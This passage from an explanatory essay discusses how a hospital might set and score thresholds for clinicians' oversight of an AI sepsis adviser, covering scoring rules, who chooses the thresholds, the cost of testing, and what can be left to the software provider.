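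| Effective correction or shutdown | 100 | 100 | Pass |
| Safe work without the system | 90 | 85 | Pass |

If the hospital averages the scores and requires 80 overall, it passes with 90. It would pass even if its doctors had caught no errors, because the average would still be above 81. Giving detection half of the total weight would lower the average to 77, and the hospital would fail. But if its doctors caught 66% of the errors and the other scores stayed the same, the average would be above 80 again.

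Taking the lowest score as the overall score gives 60, a clear fail. This rule is simple, but it treats all percentages as comparable. If a doctor with the power to cancel orders were on duty for only 85% of shifts, the hospital would meet a minimum of 80 even though nobody could cancel a wrong order on the other 15%.

Pass-or-fail gates avoid this by giving each sub-requirement its own threshold and requiring all seven to pass. They suit human command because strength in one part cannot make up for failure in another. To protect a patient from a wrong dose, a doctor must both notice it and be able to cancel it. Sterz and colleagues likewise treat each of their four conditions for effective oversight as necessary.

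Gates give the same result to a hospital whose doctors narrowly miss the detection threshold and one whose doctors catch almost nothing, so the hospital should publish its scores as well. Using several gates also makes a hospital more likely to fail through bad luck. If each gate has a 5% chance of failing a hospital that deserves to pass, and these chances are independent, the hospital has a 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30% chance of failing at least one of the seven. It could repeat a narrowly failed test with new cases and combine both sets of results, since unlimited fresh attempts would let a poor hospital pass by luck.

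After a failed gate, the hospital could switch off only part of the adviser. If 38 of the 45 missed errors concern fluids, it could turn off the fluid recommendations, keep the antibiotic ones with a pharmacist's check, and retest after retraining its doctors or changing the screen. It should agree on such consequences before the test, because people may try to defend a result once they have it.

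### Who should choose the thresholds?

Suppose the adviser makes 5,000 recommendations a year and 1% of them are seriously wrong. If doctors catch 80% of these 50 errors, ten reach patients. At 90%, five do, and at 95%, two or three do. We can calculate these numbers, but whether ten is acceptable is a value judgment, because requiring doctors to catch a higher share means more testing, more staff time and perhaps a longer wait for a useful tool.

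It also depends on what would happen without the adviser. In the 2022 study of hazards, clinicians' decisions met one of the four hazard definitions in 2.2% of the records. The original AI system chose such actions 6% less often than the clinicians did, and a version retrained to avoid them chose them 12% less often. An adviser with imperfect oversight could therefore be safer than no adviser, although some of the clinicians' decisions may have had good reasons that the records didn't show.

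Someone who cares only about harm could accept a lower catch rate as the software improves, and eventually no human review at all. But a person who believes patients are entitled to a doctor's judgment would want a fixed minimum catch rate, however accurate the software becomes.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: people can take over when the AI fails, they can detect its errors, or people and AI together do better than either alone. In the 2026 experiment, physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the advice they received, but not significantly better than physicians without AI, so they would have trouble meeting the third standard.

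The hospital also has to decide whether each threshold applies to the observed rate or to its lower limit. It applies the detection threshold to the lower limit, which demands stronger proof. It applies the time threshold to the observed rate of 92.5%, and would fail if it used the lower limit, which is only 80%. Stronger proof makes sense where an error could kill someone, but it requires a larger test. To show that doctors catch at least 90% of errors, the hospital would need 32 doctors, who would have to catch 95% of about 221 errors.

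In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that a threshold for "acceptable" belongs in a versioned document with a named owner. They sketch such a document for an AI system that advises on drug doses. A clinical safety committee owns it, and the medical director and the head of information security must approve changes. This would make it easy to find out who lowered a threshold and when. But the sketch gives patients no part in deciding what is acceptable, and its rules cover only the software, not whether clinicians catch its mistakes.

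The imaginary hospital gives the decision to a committee that includes former sepsis patients or their relatives, doctors and nurses who work nights, a pharmacist and the safety officer. Patients or relatives are included because missed errors harm patients, and night staff because they do the reviewing. The provider and the project's lead can present evidence but can't vote, because they want the adviser to pass. Members without statistical training can judge "ten errors a year or five" more easily than "80% or 90%".

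A hospital short of staff could set its thresholds low enough to pass. Publishing the thresholds and the reasons for them would discourage this, and a regulator could set a national minimum.

### What the assessment would cost

These estimates assume seven minutes per simulated case, as in the study by Festor and colleagues, plus a 15-minute briefing for each doctor in the detection test. The assessors' other hours are guesses for a hospital doing this for the first time.

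| Task | Clinician hours | Assessor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write 42 cases and have three outside clinicians judge each | 0 | 63 |
| Detection test: 16 doctors, 21 cases each | 43 | 54 |
| Cases without the adviser: 16 doctors, six each | 11 | 11 |
| Quiz and screen test | 12 | 7 |
| Ten drills | 5 | 5 |
| Check rotas, permissions and shift records | 0 | 14 |
| Analysis and report | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 71 | 174 |

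Preparing the cases and testing detection take up about two-thirds of the assessors' time. Checking the rotas, permissions and shift records takes only 8%.

The hospital could save time by running the detection test on a screen. If each case took 106 seconds, the median in the 2026 experiment, the test would take 14 clinician hours instead of 43. It also would not need an observer in the room. But doctors would no longer have to find the relevant facts on a chart or at the bedside, so their score might not reflect how well they would do on the ward.

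Sivaraman and colleagues offered physicians $75 for a session that took a median of 18 minutes, or about $250 an hour. At that rate, 71 clinician hours would cost roughly $18,000. The real cost to a hospital is paying for cover while its doctors are away from the ward.

If the provider released four new versions a year and the hospital repeated the full assessment for each, its doctors would spend 284 hours a year on tests. It makes more sense to run the full assessment after major changes and a short test of the affected functions after minor ones. Even a new display can affect which treatments physicians choose. In the 2026 experiment, physicians chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time when they saw one recommendation, but 42.9% when the same AI system listed treatments to avoid.

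### What a small hospital can leave to the provider

The provider can write the cases, build them into a test copy of the software, supply the quiz and test the screens with representative users. In the estimate above, this would save the hospital up to 70 of the 174 assessor hours. The provider can also automate some checks. In Kumar and Jha's sketch, the software compares each proposed dose with the patient's allergies and current drugs, and blocks any dose that conflicts with them. One provider can do this work for hundreds of hospitals.

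The hospital has to check its own rota, permissions and workload, because the provider doesn't control them. It also has to run the drills with its own pharmacy and find out whether its doctors can work without the adviser. The detection test also has to use the doctors who will be on duty.

That test is easier for a small hospital than the earlier calculation suggests. The design effect allows for the risk that the tested doctors differ from their untested colleagues. If a hospital has only eight doctors and tests them all, there are no untested colleagues, so about 70 errors, or nine per doctor, are enough. With 18 correct recommendations added, an on-screen test would take each doctor about an hour, including the briefing. Any doctor who joins later would have to take it too.

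The provider has an interest in planting obvious errors, so clinicians from another hospital should choose the cases and add a few of their own. Neighbouring hospitals could exchange assessors, but they should not pool their results into a single score. If doctors at four hospitals catch 90% of the errors and doctors at a fifth catch 50%, the pooled score is 82%, which hides the fifth hospital's problem.
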